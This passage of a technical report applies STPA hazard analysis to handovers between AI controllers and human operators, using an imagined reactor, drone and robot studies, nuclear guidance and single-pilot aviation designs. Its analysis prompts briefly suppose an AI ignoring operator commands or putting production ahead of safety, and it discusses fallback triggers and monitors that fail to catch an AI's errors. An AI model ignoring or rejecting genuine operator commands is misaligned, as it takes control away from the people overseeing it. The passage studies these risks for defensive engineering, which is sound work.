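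The number of prompts is a practical problem. The reactor's handover table has six unsafe control actions for the operator, so applying all 113 templates to each would produce 678 prompts, some of them near-duplicates. Harrington suggests a tool that would select the relevant templates, for example by offering those about shared control only where two controllers share an action. Someone who knows the plant would still have to decide which of the remaining scenarios could happen there.

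## Analysing an AI system as a controller

When a conventional controller opens a valve at the wrong moment, an engineer can read its program and find the faulty rule or variable. Developers train a learned controller on past data or in a simulator, so it has no such rules to read. Its process model is spread across thousands or millions of numbers that mean little individually. STPA relies on process models to explain unsafe actions, so the analyst needs another way to find out where the AI's model of the plant is wrong.

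### Testing a model that nobody can read

One option is to test the AI under many conditions and see where it fails. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) does this for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and adjusts itself to score higher. The trained program turns sensor readings directly into actions, with no separate parts for an analyst to check. Examining every combination of reading and action would take far too long, so *RL-STPA* splits the task into phases and tests each one with added disturbances, such as sensor noise, delays or wind.

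Senczyszyn and colleagues tried this on a simulated delivery drone steering around an obstacle. The drone succeeded in every run in still air and in a light breeze. Its success rate fell to 95 per cent in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55 per cent at 9 and 40 per cent at 18. It failed because its training had included too little wind, not because any part had broken. They concluded that it was safe to use in winds up to 4.5 metres per second, around obstacles of a fixed size. An analyst could test the reactor's AI in the same way, with start-up and steady running as phases and warm cooling water as a disturbance. The resulting limits could serve as fallback triggers.

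However, the drone's limit looks too generous. A 95 per cent success rate means one failure in 20, and even in still air the drone came closer to the obstacle than its safety constraint allowed. Tests like these also show which conditions are associated with failure but don't fully explain why, and they can miss rare cases or anything the simulator models incorrectly.

Some learned controllers are easier to test. Bye notes that engineers can check, to some extent, that a machine-learning algorithm gives the same output for the same input, and so treat it much like ordinary software. Bye suggests confining such a controller to a few inputs and outputs, testing it for that one use, and relying on separate safety systems if it fails. The reactor's AI sets only two flows, which makes this approach easier. But the right flows can depend on things no sensor measures, such as the catalyst's exact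 composition.

### Which steps of STPA carry over

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied ordinary STPA to three AI cases to see what changes the method needed. The cases were a linear regression model that warns doctors of late-onset sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement-learning agent that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and text-to-image models that artists use to make storyboards. From this work they developed a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

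| STPA step | What carried over | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Losses and hazards | The way of finding hazards | Losses include harms such as lost privacy; the system boundary takes in the AI's development, not just the finished model |
| 2. Control structure | Controllers, control actions and feedback | The same component may be a controller in one setting and a controlled process in another |
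| 3. Unsafe control actions | Nearly everything | Whether an action is unsafe depends more on its social setting |
| 4. Loss scenarios | Missing feedback, wrong process models and malfunctions | Retraining, updates or wider use can change what the AI does and leave existing safeguards out of date |

The change to step 2 matters for handovers. The sepsis alarm is feedback if doctors are free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm system is controlling the doctors and belongs above them in the diagram. The same could happen at the reactor after operators take over and the AI carries on as an adviser. If shift management tells operators to follow the AI's advice unless they can justify not doing so, the AI has regained much of its control without a handover.

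The insulin agent is the closest of the three to the reactor's AI because it acts without anyone approving each dose. Rismani and colleagues found 17 unsafe control actions in the dosing loop and made an initial list of seven loss scenarios, including a faulty glucose sensor and a badly designed reward. But the patient in that diagram cannot take control, so the case tests STPA on a learned controller but not on a handover.

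The new class of scenarios in step 4 can also arise without AI, so they overstate the case when they describe it as unique to AI. Companies update conventional software too, and at Moerdijk nobody repeated the safety tests after the catalyst changed. AI differs because retraining can alter its behaviour in places nobody meant to change, whereas a programmer can list the lines changed in an ordinary program.

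### Prompts for finding lost control

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* supplies prompts for step 4. It goes around the control loop and lists ways in which an AI could make each part fail. These are some of the prompts, adapted to the reactor:

- **The operator's decisions:** Does the plant depend on the AI so much that people hesitate to switch it off? Has management relaxed a safety rule because there has been no accident yet?
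- **The operator's mental model:** Does the operator overestimate or underestimate what the AI can do? Would anyone notice if conditions moved outside its training data?
- **The AI:** Could it put production ahead of safety, or ignore a command that conflicts with its goal?
- **The connections:** Could the AI reject a genuine command because it does not accept that the command came from the operator?

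The prompt about speed is especially useful for handovers. If an AI acts faster than a person can respond, the person has to predict what it will do, and is likely to predict poorly. In the earlier timing example, the operator needed 90 seconds to understand the situation. An AI that recalculates the flows every second could change them 90 times in that period, so the settings the operator read first may be out of date when they take over.

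The difference in speed can also affect the condition of the plant at handover. An AI that makes a correction every second can safely run the reactor closer to its pressure limit than a person could. If it hands over near that limit, the operator takes over a reactor that only the AI was quick enough to control. The analyst should check whether a person could hold the plant in the state the AI normally keeps it in.

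The prompts cover a human controlling a process that contains AI, during normal operation. They exclude automated AI controllers, AI that assists a human controller and groups of interacting AI agents. The paper also lists hybrid human-AI controllers, AI that modifies its own training and systems with no single controller among the cases not yet fully addressed. The prompts therefore suit the arrow from the operator to the reactor's AI, but not the arrow from the AI to the conventional controller. They also don't fully cover the handover itself, when the operator and the AI may briefly share control. The paper reports that the prompts were straightforward to use on an imagined AI that monitors chat messages for bomb threats, but it does not compare them with another method.

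### A fallback trigger that never fires

Suppose the reactor's AI requests a takeover if a sensor fails, if the water valve is more than 95 per cent open, or if its own confidence falls below 80 per cent. The analyst adds this entry to the table:

**UCA-17:** The AI does not request a takeover when the catalyst is reacting and the reaction is behaving in a way that was not in the AI's training data [H-2.1, H-2.2].

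The AI learned from three years of batches made with one supplier's catalyst. The company then switches to another supplier, whose catalyst starts working more slowly but later produces heat faster. The loss scenario runs as follows:

1. The temperature rises slowly at the start of a batch. In the training data this meant there was too little catalyst, so the AI adds more.
2. The temperature then starts to climb quickly. In earlier batches a climb at this stage levelled off without help, so the AI leaves the water valve 60 per cent open. It calculates a 97 per cent chance that the temperature will stay within limits.
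3. No trigger fires, because the sensors work, the valve has plenty of travel left and the AI's confidence is high. The AI sends no takeover request.
4. The high-temperature alarm, which does not depend on the AI, eventually sounds. By then, more catalyst is reacting than the cooling can handle even with the valve fully open.

The confidence trigger failed because the AI's confidence came from the same training as its mistake. Checking that each reading was within the range of the training data would not have helped, because each temperature and flow was within that range and only their combination was new. A separate calculation might have caught the problem by comparing the heat the reaction should have produced so far with the heat the cooling had removed.

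Thomas's classes help separate the possible causes. If no reading distinguishes the new catalyst from the old one until it is too late, the problem is missing feedback, and training the AI further on data from the same sensors won't solve it. If the readings showed an unusual pattern but the AI treated it as normal, the problem is in the controller. The analyst should also look higher up the diagram, where shift management is supposed to tell the developer about changes to the plant but may not have thought of a new supplier as one.

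Dobbe describes a fatal crash in May 2016, when a Tesla Model S using Autopilot hit a truck crossing a Florida highway. US investigators found that the car's automated control system was not designed to identify a truck crossing its path and could not recognise the coming crash. The design also let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. A takeover request that depends on the automation recognising a hazard can't warn of hazards the automation misses.

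### Average ability and consistency

Some AI systems report how uncertain they are, including one that predicts how leaking hydrogen would spread. An AI's reported confidence can work as a fallback trigger only if it discriminates well, meaning that it is higher when the AI is right than when it is wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from calibration, which is how closely the AI's confidence matches how often it is right. An AI that reports 90 per cent confidence every time and is right 90 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless as a trigger because it never drops when the AI is about to make a mistake.

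Some AI systems can now adapt and generalise, although older lists of AI's limits often say that AI cannot. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 large language models, which are general-purpose AI systems, on 544 newly written questions that people find easy. The questions came in groups of four variations on the same task. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, and the leading models did about as well on the variations as on the original questions. A controller trained for one narrow job may still generalise poorly, as the drone's performance in wind shows. For such a controller, the gaps in training data that Mascherona and colleagues list among the causes of bad takeovers are still a concern.

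For a fallback trigger, consistency matters more than average ability. Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model answered all four questions in a group correctly on all four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86 per cent, and the best reached 92. Individual human testers answered about 91 per cent of the original questions correctly on one attempt.

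On average, about half of the lost consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the other half from questions it got right only some of the time. A designer who ran the reactor's AI several times and compared the results would therefore find the intermittent errors but miss any that the AI makes every time.

The models' wrong answers did not reliably include a warning. Answers from Anthropic's models included doubt or alternatives in 39 per cent of the failed cases, compared with 14 per cent for Google's and 7 per cent for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues did not check how often correct answers included doubt, so we can't tell from these figures whether doubt is a useful warning sign.

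These percentages should not be applied directly to a control room, because every question had caused at least one model to fail during development, and 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misreading images. But the gap between average and consistent performance matters for any trigger that has to work every time. An AI that recognises 98 per cent of the conditions for a takeover misses one in 50. Bye makes a similar point about nuclear plants, where the required failure rates are around one in a million, far lower than that of an AI that is right 94 per cent of the time.

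It is less clear how quickly consistency is improving. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over two years and found that large gains in ability brought only small gains in reliability. In the newer test, however, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50 per cent on the 16-answer measure and version 5.2 scored 74 per cent.

A controller can produce consistent final results and still have problems during the task. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring everything an AI does during a task, not just how the task ends. The reactor's AI might finish every batch at the right temperature but twice let the pressure come close to its limit.

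### When an update changes the AI

A better AI can still surprise operators who are used to the old one. Suppose the reactor's AI has for two years requested a takeover when the water valve was 90 per cent open. The developer then updates the AI to reduce the catalyst during a batch, so it can safely wait until the valve is 98 per cent open. Takeovers become rarer, which looks like an improvement.

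Operators have learned to get ready at 85 per cent and expect a request at 90. With the valve at 94 per cent and no request, one operator may decide that the AI has failed and take over unnecessarily. Another may assume that the AI is coping, even if this time its fault detection really has crashed. When a request does arrive, less cooling is left than operators are used to. The analyst can record the cause as an unsafe control action by the developer:

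**UCA-18:** AI developer installs an update that changes when the AI requests takeover before operators have practised with the new version [H-2.1].

In the language-model tests, one upgrade changed more than average performance. Users can often set how much reasoning a model does before answering. Turning this setting down lowered the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the 16-answer measure by only 2.5 percentage points. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher at the top setting, 92 per cent against 83, but dropped by at least 18 points at the low setting and fell below the older model. Users who had learned that the low setting was nearly as good would have been wrong after the upgrade.

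The developer's update notices can describe intended changes, but the developer may not know about unintended ones. In the imagined chat-monitoring system, adding one keyword could make the AI less accurate at judging messages in general. The developer could look for such side effects by running the old and new versions on the same recorded batches and comparing when each requests a takeover.

Rismani et al. and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* both identify updates as a hazard, but neither measures how updates affect operators. It is therefore unclear how much practice operators need with a new version, or how long they keep expecting it to behave like the old one.

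An AI that keeps learning while it runs is even harder to manage. The insulin agent is meant to adapt to each patient. If the reactor's AI adapted similarly, its behaviour could change a little with every batch, and there would be no installation date on which to warn or retrain the operators.

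## Turning scenarios into requirements, priorities and tests

Loss scenarios describe how the reactor could reach an unsafe state. Engineers still have to turn them into requirements that someone can implement and test, and decide which to work on first.

### From a scenario to a test

Inverting the unsafe control actions, as in step 3, gives a first set of requirements. *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (NEI 20-07, 2021) does this for a system that automatically shuts down a nuclear reactor. It is a draft from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US nuclear industry's trade association.

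Inversion works less well for operators' unsafe control actions. UCA-5a becomes "the operator shall take control when the AI has lost valid cooling data and catalyst is reacting", which engineers cannot build into the system. The loss scenarios are more useful because they explain why the operator might not take control. The table traces two of them from loss to test.

| Link | Feedback scenario | Mental-model scenario |
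|---|---|---|
| Losses and hazard | L-1, L-2; H-2.1 | L-1, L-2; H-2.3 |
| Unsafe control action | UCA-5a | UCA-5a |
| Loss scenario | **LS-1:** The flow signal stops. The AI and the screen keep using the last reading, so the operator sees a normal flow and leaves the AI in control. | **LS-2:** The AI has stopped adjusting the water. The screen shows "flow data invalid" and "AI in control", and the operator thinks the AI is still adjusting the water. |
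| Safety constraint | The operator must learn that the cooling data are invalid in time to act. | The operator must be able to tell whether anyone is adjusting the water. |
| Design requirement | **R-1:** Within 40 seconds of the last valid reading, the desk shall sound an alarm and show "cooling data invalid". | **R-2:** The screen shall show who has authority and, on a separate line, whether that controller is adjusting each flow. |
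| Test | **T-1:** Stop the flow signal at several points in a simulated batch. The alarm must sound within 40 seconds every time. | **T-2:** Stop the AI's adjustments in a simulator without a takeover request. The operator must enter a suitable water flow within 120 seconds of the warning. |
| Person responsible | Control-system engineer | Display designer |

Writing the test can expose a weakness in the requirement. An engineer might meet R-1 by checking the time stamp on each reading, and the design would pass T-1. But if the meter sticks and keeps sending the same value with new time stamps, no alarm will sound. T-1 therefore needs a second version with a stuck meter, and R-1 needs a check that doesn't rely on the meter alone, such as comparing the reported flow with the water's temperature rise in the condenser.

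NEI 20-07 contains a similar scenario, in which an operator bypasses a sensor signal and the software keeps reading the last good value. The Nuclear Energy Institute suggests six measures, including redundant channels, a rule against bypassing more than one at a time, and software that ignores the bypassed channel when it makes a decision. None of the six involves warning the operator. That may be reasonable for a system that can shut the reactor down by itself, but a handover depends on the operator knowing that the software is using an old value.

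T-2 is harder to run because it needs people. If ten operators tried it and the true failure rate were 26 per cent, all ten would still pass about one time in 20. Sherry and Bashatah proposed a limit of 0.1 per cent late responses, and demonstrating that with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 takeovers without a late one. Ten operators can still reveal that a display is confusing, especially if someone asks them afterwards what they thought the AI was doing. Asking during the test could give the answer away.

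The record must also show where each number came from. The 40 seconds in R-1 comes from the earlier timing example, in which the request had to reach the operator within 60 seconds. If the table gives only the number, someone trying to reduce false alarms might change it to 90. If a new catalyst heats up faster, an engineer can follow the recorded links from the timing calculation to R-1 and T-1 and update both.

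Links can also reveal missing requirements. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) presents an STPA of warehouse robots at Amazon Robotics, with eight requirements that each have a pass mark and a test method. One unsafe control action is that the robot does not change its route when its path leads into a restricted zone. The only requirement linked to it is a general one about monitoring performance. A reviewer can quickly see this and ask whether the robot needs a requirement about out-of-date maps.

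The links have to be specific for this to work. One row of Negri's summary table groups five unsafe control actions, eight scenarios and six requirements, so it doesn't show which requirement addresses which scenario. Researchers at VTT have proposed a fifth step for STPA that turns loss scenarios into system requirements, connects them to countermeasures and names a person responsible for each. Naming someone matters for handover scenarios because the display designer, the AI developer or the training department could be responsible for one like LS-2, and each may expect another to deal with it.

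### Choosing how the handover works

Many scenarios stem from the same few decisions about the handover. Dobbe thinks a general recipe for sharing control between people and AI is unrealistic because too much depends on the setting. The options below are for the running example, and each has a drawback.

| Decision | Option | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Who may start a handover to the operator? | Only the operator | The AI cannot pass on a problem while the operator is looking at another unit. |
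| | The operator or the AI | The AI may interrupt at a bad moment, and needless requests teach operators to ignore it. |
| | Also a separate monitor | The monitor can catch faults the AI misses, but can also raise false alarms. |
| Must the operator confirm? | No, the AI releases control after its request | Nobody may be there. |
| | Yes, with one button | A button press does not show that the operator understands the situation. |
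| | Yes, by entering the first flow setting | This takes longer, and a faulty AI must not stay in control in the meantime. |
| What does the screen show? | "AI fault, take control" | The operator has to find out what is wrong. |
| | The reason, the spare cooling and the AI's next planned change | The operator has more to read, and some of it may rest on the faulty data. |
| What happens if nobody accepts? | The AI carries on | The fault may prevent it from controlling the flows properly. |
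| | The controller holds the last settings | The reactor may need different ones, as in the English accident. |
| | The system calls a second operator | That person needs time to arrive and understand the problem. |
| | The plant shuts down | The company loses the batch, and the restart brings its own dangers. |

For this reactor, the operator, the AI and a separate monitor should all be able to start a handover, because the AI may not notice its own mistakes. If the AI can still control the flows, it should continue until the operator enters a first setting. If it can't, the conventional controller should move the valves to settings chosen in advance for that phase of the batch. The screen should show the reason for the handover and the spare cooling capacity first, with everything else on a second page.

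Dobbe takes three design principles from Leveson that help with the details. The first is to give operators more than one way to act, so that a single error can't stop them from making the system safe. The reactor's emergency stop does this if it bypasses the AI. But it also adds another piece of equipment to test and another button that someone could press by accident.

**Incremental control** means giving operators enough time and feedback to act, in several small steps where possible. The operator might take over the water first, watch the temperature respond, and then take over the catalyst. This is easier than managing both flows at once, but for a minute or so the AI would control the catalyst while the operator controlled the water. The screen would therefore have to show who controls each flow, and the AI would have to stop adding catalyst if the operator reduced the water. In a fast-moving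 fault, there may not be time to hand over control in steps.

**Error tolerance** means letting operators see a reversible mistake and correct it before it does harm. When the operator gives control back, the AI could display the flows it intends to set and wait ten seconds before applying them. An operator who had forgotten that the water meter was still faulty might notice a strange number and cancel. The conventional controller could also limit how fast a new setting takes effect, so that typing 10 instead of 100 doesn't cut off the cooling at once. This limit would also slow down correct actions, so it shouldn't apply to increases in cooling or to the emergency stop.

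Some situations call for a safe state instead of a handover, such as when the process moves too fast for a person, when the fault has removed the information the operator would need, or when nobody has acted by the deadline. In the earlier timing example, pressure passes its limit after 240 seconds and the plant needs 60 seconds to respond. If an automatic shutdown takes effect as quickly as the operator's changes, it has to start within 180 seconds.

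The designers also have to find out which state is safe. The shutdown has to open the water valve fully as well as close the catalyst valve, because the catalyst already in the reactor goes on producing heat. If the original fault is a loss of cooling water, the plant needs something else, such as a chemical that stops the reaction. At Moerdijk, the automatic response trapped gas inside the reactor, so analysts should analyze the shutdown with STPA like any other control action.

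A US rule cited in NEI 20-07 requires nuclear protection systems to fail into a safe or otherwise acceptable state if they lose power, become disconnected or face conditions such as fire or flooding. This is a good minimum for the reactor's AI, but the AI can be confidently wrong while it still has power and a working connection. A design that responds only to the conditions in the rule would then leave it in control.

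### Which scenarios to deal with first

VTT's analysis of a digital feedwater system produced more than 140 unsafe control actions and about 400 loss scenarios. Ordinary STPA doesn't rank them, so a scenario that could destroy the plant appears in the same list as one that would cause a brief nuisance.

The VTT researchers tried a **risk priority number**, a score used in FMEA, and found it useful for screening. In its usual form, analysts rate each problem from 1 to 10 for severity, likely frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three ratings. The result can be misleading because very different problems can get the same score. A reactor explosion rated 10 for severity, 1 for frequency and 4 for detection scores 40, as does a spoiled batch rated 4, 5 and 2. If one analyst rates the explosion's frequency 2 instead of 1, its score doubles.

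The US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) sponsored a different approach, HAZCADS (Hazards and Consequences Analysis for Digital Systems), which combines STPA with fault trees. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Each minimal combination is called a cut set. HAZCADS adds unsafe control actions to the tree alongside ordinary failures such as a broken pump.

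For the reactor, one cut set for excess pressure might be that the AI sets the water too low and the automatic trip fails. The reactor could survive either failure alone. But if the AI and the trip both rely on the same flow meter, a single bad reading could cause both failures, and the scenario should move to the top of the list.

Williams and Clark (2019), in *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis in Nuclear Power*, tried HAZCADS on an invented feedwater system with two steam generators. The ordinary fault tree had 36 cut sets. Adding the unsafe control actions raised the number to 256, of which 120 mixed digital and physical problems and 100 involved no physical failure. Eight of the 18 digital components appeared in none of the cut sets, so the plant could concentrate its protection on the other ten.

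In a second example, Williams and Clark, in *Addressing Cyber Hazards in Nuclear Power Plants with Systems Theoretic-Informed Fault Trees*, analysed a laboratory rig that pumps water through a cooling tank. The ordinary fault tree suggested that draining the tank took two separate failures. Adding the control actions showed that either the operator's workstation or a network switch could drain it alone by sending a wrong combination of commands. The rig's fan controller played no part in draining the tank but might matter a great deal if the hazard were overheating, so a component that drops out of the tree for one hazard still has to be considered for others.

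Fault trees are less suited to the timing of a handover. The AI could release control and the operator could take it, both as intended, and still leave the 45-second gap found earlier. An analyst has to enter that gap in the tree as an event, so they must first find it with STPA.

NEI 20-07 ranks the system first and then scores the countermeasures. Analysts assume that the whole digital system fails, then use the plant's probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how often accidents would happen, to calculate how much more frequent core damage would become. An increase of between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 per year puts the system in the strictest grade, A. An increase of no more than one in a million per year puts it in grade D. If the increase is above one in 1,000 per year, designers must change the system. A similar scale with limits ten times lower covers large early releases of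 radioactive material, and the stricter of the two results applies.

The team then scores each countermeasure for qualities such as its type and strength. A technical measure built into the system gets a higher score than an ad hoc one. The formula for effectiveness is:

*effectiveness = log₂(score 1 × score 2 × … × a scaling constant)*

Doubling any one score therefore adds one point. When several measures deal with the same scenario, the best one counts in full, and each one after it has two-thirds the weight of the one before. This is meant to stop a team from reaching a high target by adding many weak measures, such as five reminders to check the flow meter.

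The formula is less objective than it looks. The Nuclear Energy Institute says scoring removes potential bias, but it also calls the starting scores "arbitrary values" and leaves the pass marks to EPRI's procedures. Before the draft appeared, staff at the US regulator, the NRC, wrote in *Comments and Questions for NEI 20-07 New PRA-Based Approach* (2021) that the scoring appeared "subjective and possibly licensee dependent", meaning that two plant owners might score the same measure differently. They also asked for the reasoning behind the logarithm. The guidance was still a draft in March 2025, when the NRC released a response about fees for its review.

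Another objection is that ranking of any kind brings back the probabilities STPA was designed to avoid. Following Leveson, Dobbe suggests that there may be better ways to understand risk than probabilistic analysis, and argues that such analysis can combine many different dangers into one figure without describing them or how to guard against them. The problem is worse for an AI that nobody has installed yet, because no plant has records of how often its operators misread "AI in control" and any frequency rating would be a guess.

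The reply is that a plant with 400 scenarios and five engineers will rank them anyway, perhaps by whichever seems easiest to fix. HAZCADS and NEI 20-07 also avoid part of the objection. Williams and Clark judge their cut sets by type, without estimating how often each unsafe control action happens. NEI 20-07 uses accident probabilities to set the grade, but it assumes that the system has failed, so nobody has to guess how often the software will go wrong. The objection applies most to the risk priority number, since one of its three ratings is usually a rough probability.

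Using scores to decide which scenarios to address first is easier to defend than using them to decide which to ignore. For the reactor, a team could start with potentially fatal scenarios that have no safeguard independent of the AI, the operator and the flow meter, which would put LS-1 near the top. The team should keep the lower-ranked scenarios on record, with the reasons for their ranking, because a change to the plant could make one of them urgent.

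### Testing before and during operation

Each unsafe control action provides most of a test case because it specifies the controller, the action and the context. Testers should run tests for opposite unsafe control actions together. An AI that requested a takeover every minute would pass a test for UCA-1, a missing request, but fail one for UCA-2, a needless request while the operator is busy elsewhere. Testers should also vary the contexts from step 1, for instance by running the same fault on a hot day and at shift change.

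Different requirements need different tests. Negri plans to inject faults to check that a robot slows down, overload its communications to check that commands arrive, and compare its estimated position with its true one. Testers could run the reactor's AI through thousands of simulated batches in the same way. Operators can do far fewer. They also expect something to go wrong in a simulator, so they will probably respond faster than on an ordinary night shift. Mixing uneventful sessions with ones that contain faults would reduce this effect a little.

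Some problems appear only after the plant has started running. Dobbe cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's finding that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, especially under pressure to cut costs. Analysts can prepare for this by listing the assumptions behind their requirements and giving each one a measurement and a limit. The reactor's list might include these:

- The cooling water stays below 25 degrees.
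- Operators enter a suitable flow within 120 seconds of a request.
- The catalyst comes from the supplier whose batches trained the AI.
- The operator has no more than one other unit to watch.

If the usual response time rises from 80 seconds to 110, nothing has gone wrong yet, but most of the margin is gone. An AI that requests only two takeovers a year won't provide enough data to show such a rise, so the plant would also need regular drills.

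Measurements won't reveal everything operators notice. Dobbe recommends audits, investigations and reporting systems, but notes that people may not report problems if the reporting system is hard to use, nobody follows up, or they fear that someone will use the information against them. At the reactor, shift management's review of every takeover could likewise discourage operators from taking over.

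Software can also monitor some assumptions continuously. Negri proposes a **runtime safety supervisor**, a separate layer between the human operator and the robot's navigation system. One part checks for unfamiliar inputs, failing sensors, delays and gradual changes in the AI's performance. Another predicts what is about to happen. A third can slow the robot down or stop it, whereas the existing design assumed in the analysis can only carry on or make an emergency stop. In one scenario, the colour of the warehouse lighting shifts and the AI's accuracy falls from 98.2 to 91.7 per cent over three months without setting off an alarm. The supervisor is meant to detect this decline while it is still small.

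The supervisor also requires the robot to acknowledge a safety command within 10 milliseconds, and otherwise resends it up to three times. The reactor could use the same check for its "take control" command, with a warning to the operator if the AI doesn't acknowledge it. Slowing down is harder to adapt to the reactor, because a reactor full of catalyst still needs cooling, while a warehouse robot that stops is usually harmless.

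The supervisor is only a proposal. In March 2026 Amazon Robotics was still working on the analysis, design and simulation, and had not yet scheduled a 30-day pilot with ten robots. Negri counts the design as meeting all eight requirements but gives no test results. Some of the pass marks look loose for a hazardous plant. The supervisor could pass with about 1,000 misses, because it has to detect only 98 per cent of hazards in 50,000 test scenarios, and almost 2 per cent of its interventions could create a new hazard. At the reactor, the supervisor would be another controller on the diagram, with its own unsafe control actions, such as starting a shutdown while the operator is halfway through taking over.

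## Applications in aviation

An airliner has two pilots partly so that one can take over when the other is ill, overloaded or wrong. The second pilot is already on the flight deck and has been following the flight. Some manufacturers would like one pilot to fly during cruise while the other sleeps, and airliners could later have only one pilot for the whole flight. A lone pilot might have to hand over to the aircraft's automation, to a colleague who has just woken up, or to a remote co-pilot in a ground control centre.

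Airlines do not yet fly large passenger jets with a single pilot, so STPA studies of single-pilot flight examine proposed designs. These studies deal mainly with automation and remote pilots, not AI. Operating experience comes from small aircraft and from the short rests that airline pilots already take on the flight deck.

### When the only pilot is incapacitated

Schmid and Stanton (2019), in *A future airliner's reduced-crew*, used STPA to examine what would happen if the only pilot on an airliner fell ill or tried to crash it. In their concept, a remote co-pilot at a ground station supports the pilot over a data link. The co-pilot always helps with planning and navigation during departure and arrival, serving four to six aircraft in turn. During the cruise, the co-pilot helps only when needed. The pilot can use a lever at any time to call for help or hand over control, for example to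 visit the lavatory.

Three automated systems support the handover. One monitors the pilot's health, another looks for dangerous or unauthorised entries into the aircraft's systems, and the third can block the pilot's commands and transfer control to the ground. A worrying health reading or a suspicious entry brings in the remote co-pilot to help. The systems trigger a full handover if their data indicate that the pilot is incapacitated or that nobody on board is in control. In an emergency, the remote co-pilot can also take control without waiting for them.

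The control structure runs from international and national regulators, through airlines and manufacturers, down to the crew and the aircraft. The pilot and the remote co-pilot are both at crew level, and the pilot normally has authority. Their ranks change once the pilot can be locked out from the ground. This is the dynamic hierarchy that Kopeikin and colleagues describe.

Schmid and Stanton then took six real events on aircraft with two or more crew and worked out how each might go under the new concept. In four of them, a pilot fell ill and a colleague landed safely. In 2012, for example, the captain of an Etihad flight approaching Abu Dhabi became incoherent and slumped in his seat, so the first officer took over. The other two were deliberate crashes, which Schmid and Stanton modelled separately because their causes differed so much. The table summarises the main unsafe behaviour.

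| Case | Unsafe behaviour in the one-pilot version | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Illness, based on four flights | The pilot stops reacting or neglects duties, and help may come late | The health monitor alerts the ground, and the remote co-pilot takes over and lands |
| Japan Airlines 350, Tokyo, 1984 | The captain ignores height warnings, jumps up from the seat, then tries to cancel the autopilot and cut the thrust | The automation blocks the captain's commands and passes control to the ground |
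| Germanwings 9525, French Alps, 2015 | The pilot does not report being unfit to fly, and later selects an altitude of 100 feet during the cruise | The automation treats the selection as a loss of control, blocks further commands and passes control to the ground |

The most important finding is that the remote co-pilot cannot take over if the pilot collapses and the data link fails at the same time. Schmid and Stanton conclude that only an automatic landing system on board could deal with this. No one on the ground could check whether the health monitor was right, and the aircraft would have to choose an airport and land there by itself, even though the concept relies on a person on the ground.

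Deciding when to take control away from a pilot is harder. On the flight before the Germanwings crash, the co-pilot briefly selected an altitude of 100 feet. The monitoring system would probably have detected this, but the commercial pilot who reviewed the study said that even a human pilot would find such an entry hard to evaluate. Schmid and Stanton suggest considering how long a dangerous setting lasts, in combination with other measures. Waiting would reduce false alarms but leave less time for recovery.

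The two tables of unsafe control actions cover only actions that a controller gives or withholds, and omit the columns for timing and duration. They also have no entry for automation that locks out a healthy pilot. Such a lockout could easily happen after a loss of cabin pressure, when a pilot descends fast with the engines at idle. The descent would look a little like the Germanwings one, and a system that blocked it could kill the people on board.

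Schmid and Stanton say their concept could prevent both deliberate crashes, but this assumes that the monitoring works. In the research they review, a wristband assessed physical signals with about 90 per cent reliability, and a brain-imaging method classified mental workload correctly 76 to 92 per cent of the time. Neither showed whether a pilot was still fit to fly. Systems for detecting dangerous entries were more developed, though pilots doubted how one prototype interpreted threats. One pilot checked the STPA results, and nobody had tested the combined concept in a simulator.

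### A pilot on the ground during a loss of cabin pressure

A loss of cabin pressure can incapacitate everyone on the flight deck but would not affect a pilot on the ground. In *Modelling Distributed Crewing in Commercial Aircraft with STAMP*, Revell, Allison and colleagues (2018) examined whether this would make a remote co-pilot safer than a second pilot on board. Their design keeps today's cockpit and gives the ground pilot identical controls and instruments.

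The design was compared with the events of Helios Airways flight 522 in August 2005. The Boeing 737 left Larnaca for Athens with its cabin pressurisation set to manual. The crew did not notice, and when the cabin-altitude warning sounded, they mistook it for a take-off configuration warning. They never went through the checklist that would have told them to put on oxygen masks and descend to 10,000 feet. Lack of oxygen incapacitated them, the aircraft flew on until it ran out of fuel, and all 121 people aboard died.

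Revell and colleagues started from two hazards: the crew fail to ensure an adequate oxygen supply, and the aircraft fails to descend to a safe altitude. They held three workshops, each with a different pilot. They found 11 control actions and 78 unsafe control actions for present two-pilot flying. Adding the ground station to the analysis brought another 8 control actions and 54 unsafe control actions, but these higher counts reflect the extra analysis and do not mean that flying with a ground station is more dangerous.

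In the Helios case, the ground pilot would have seen the pressure warning and could have alerted the crew, gone through the checklist with them or flown the descent remotely. The analysis also led to an inexpensive way to detect a lack of oxygen. If the pilot on board reads each checklist step aloud, the ground pilot may hear signs of confusion and take control.

The ground pilot could still respond too late, most likely because they were busy with other aircraft taking off or landing. Revell and colleagues propose a safety supervisor at the ground station, who could deal with the emergency or relieve the ground pilot of other work. They also suggest a checklist that prompts the crew when they miss a step, and an automatic Mayday call that repeats until air traffic control acknowledges it. These two measures could also help ordinary two-pilot crews. The Helios cockpit recorder picked up a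 Mayday message that was not transmitted because nobody had pressed the button.

Revell and colleagues assumed a perfect data link with no delay, so their analysis omits the most important failure in Schmid and Stanton's. They also thought the ground pilot was unlikely to share the crew's wrong mental model. That may be too optimistic, since both Helios pilots failed to recognise the warning and the ground pilot would have identical instruments. A separate display showing "cabin pressure low" might be more useful than a copy of the cockpit.

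### Voice commands on the final approach

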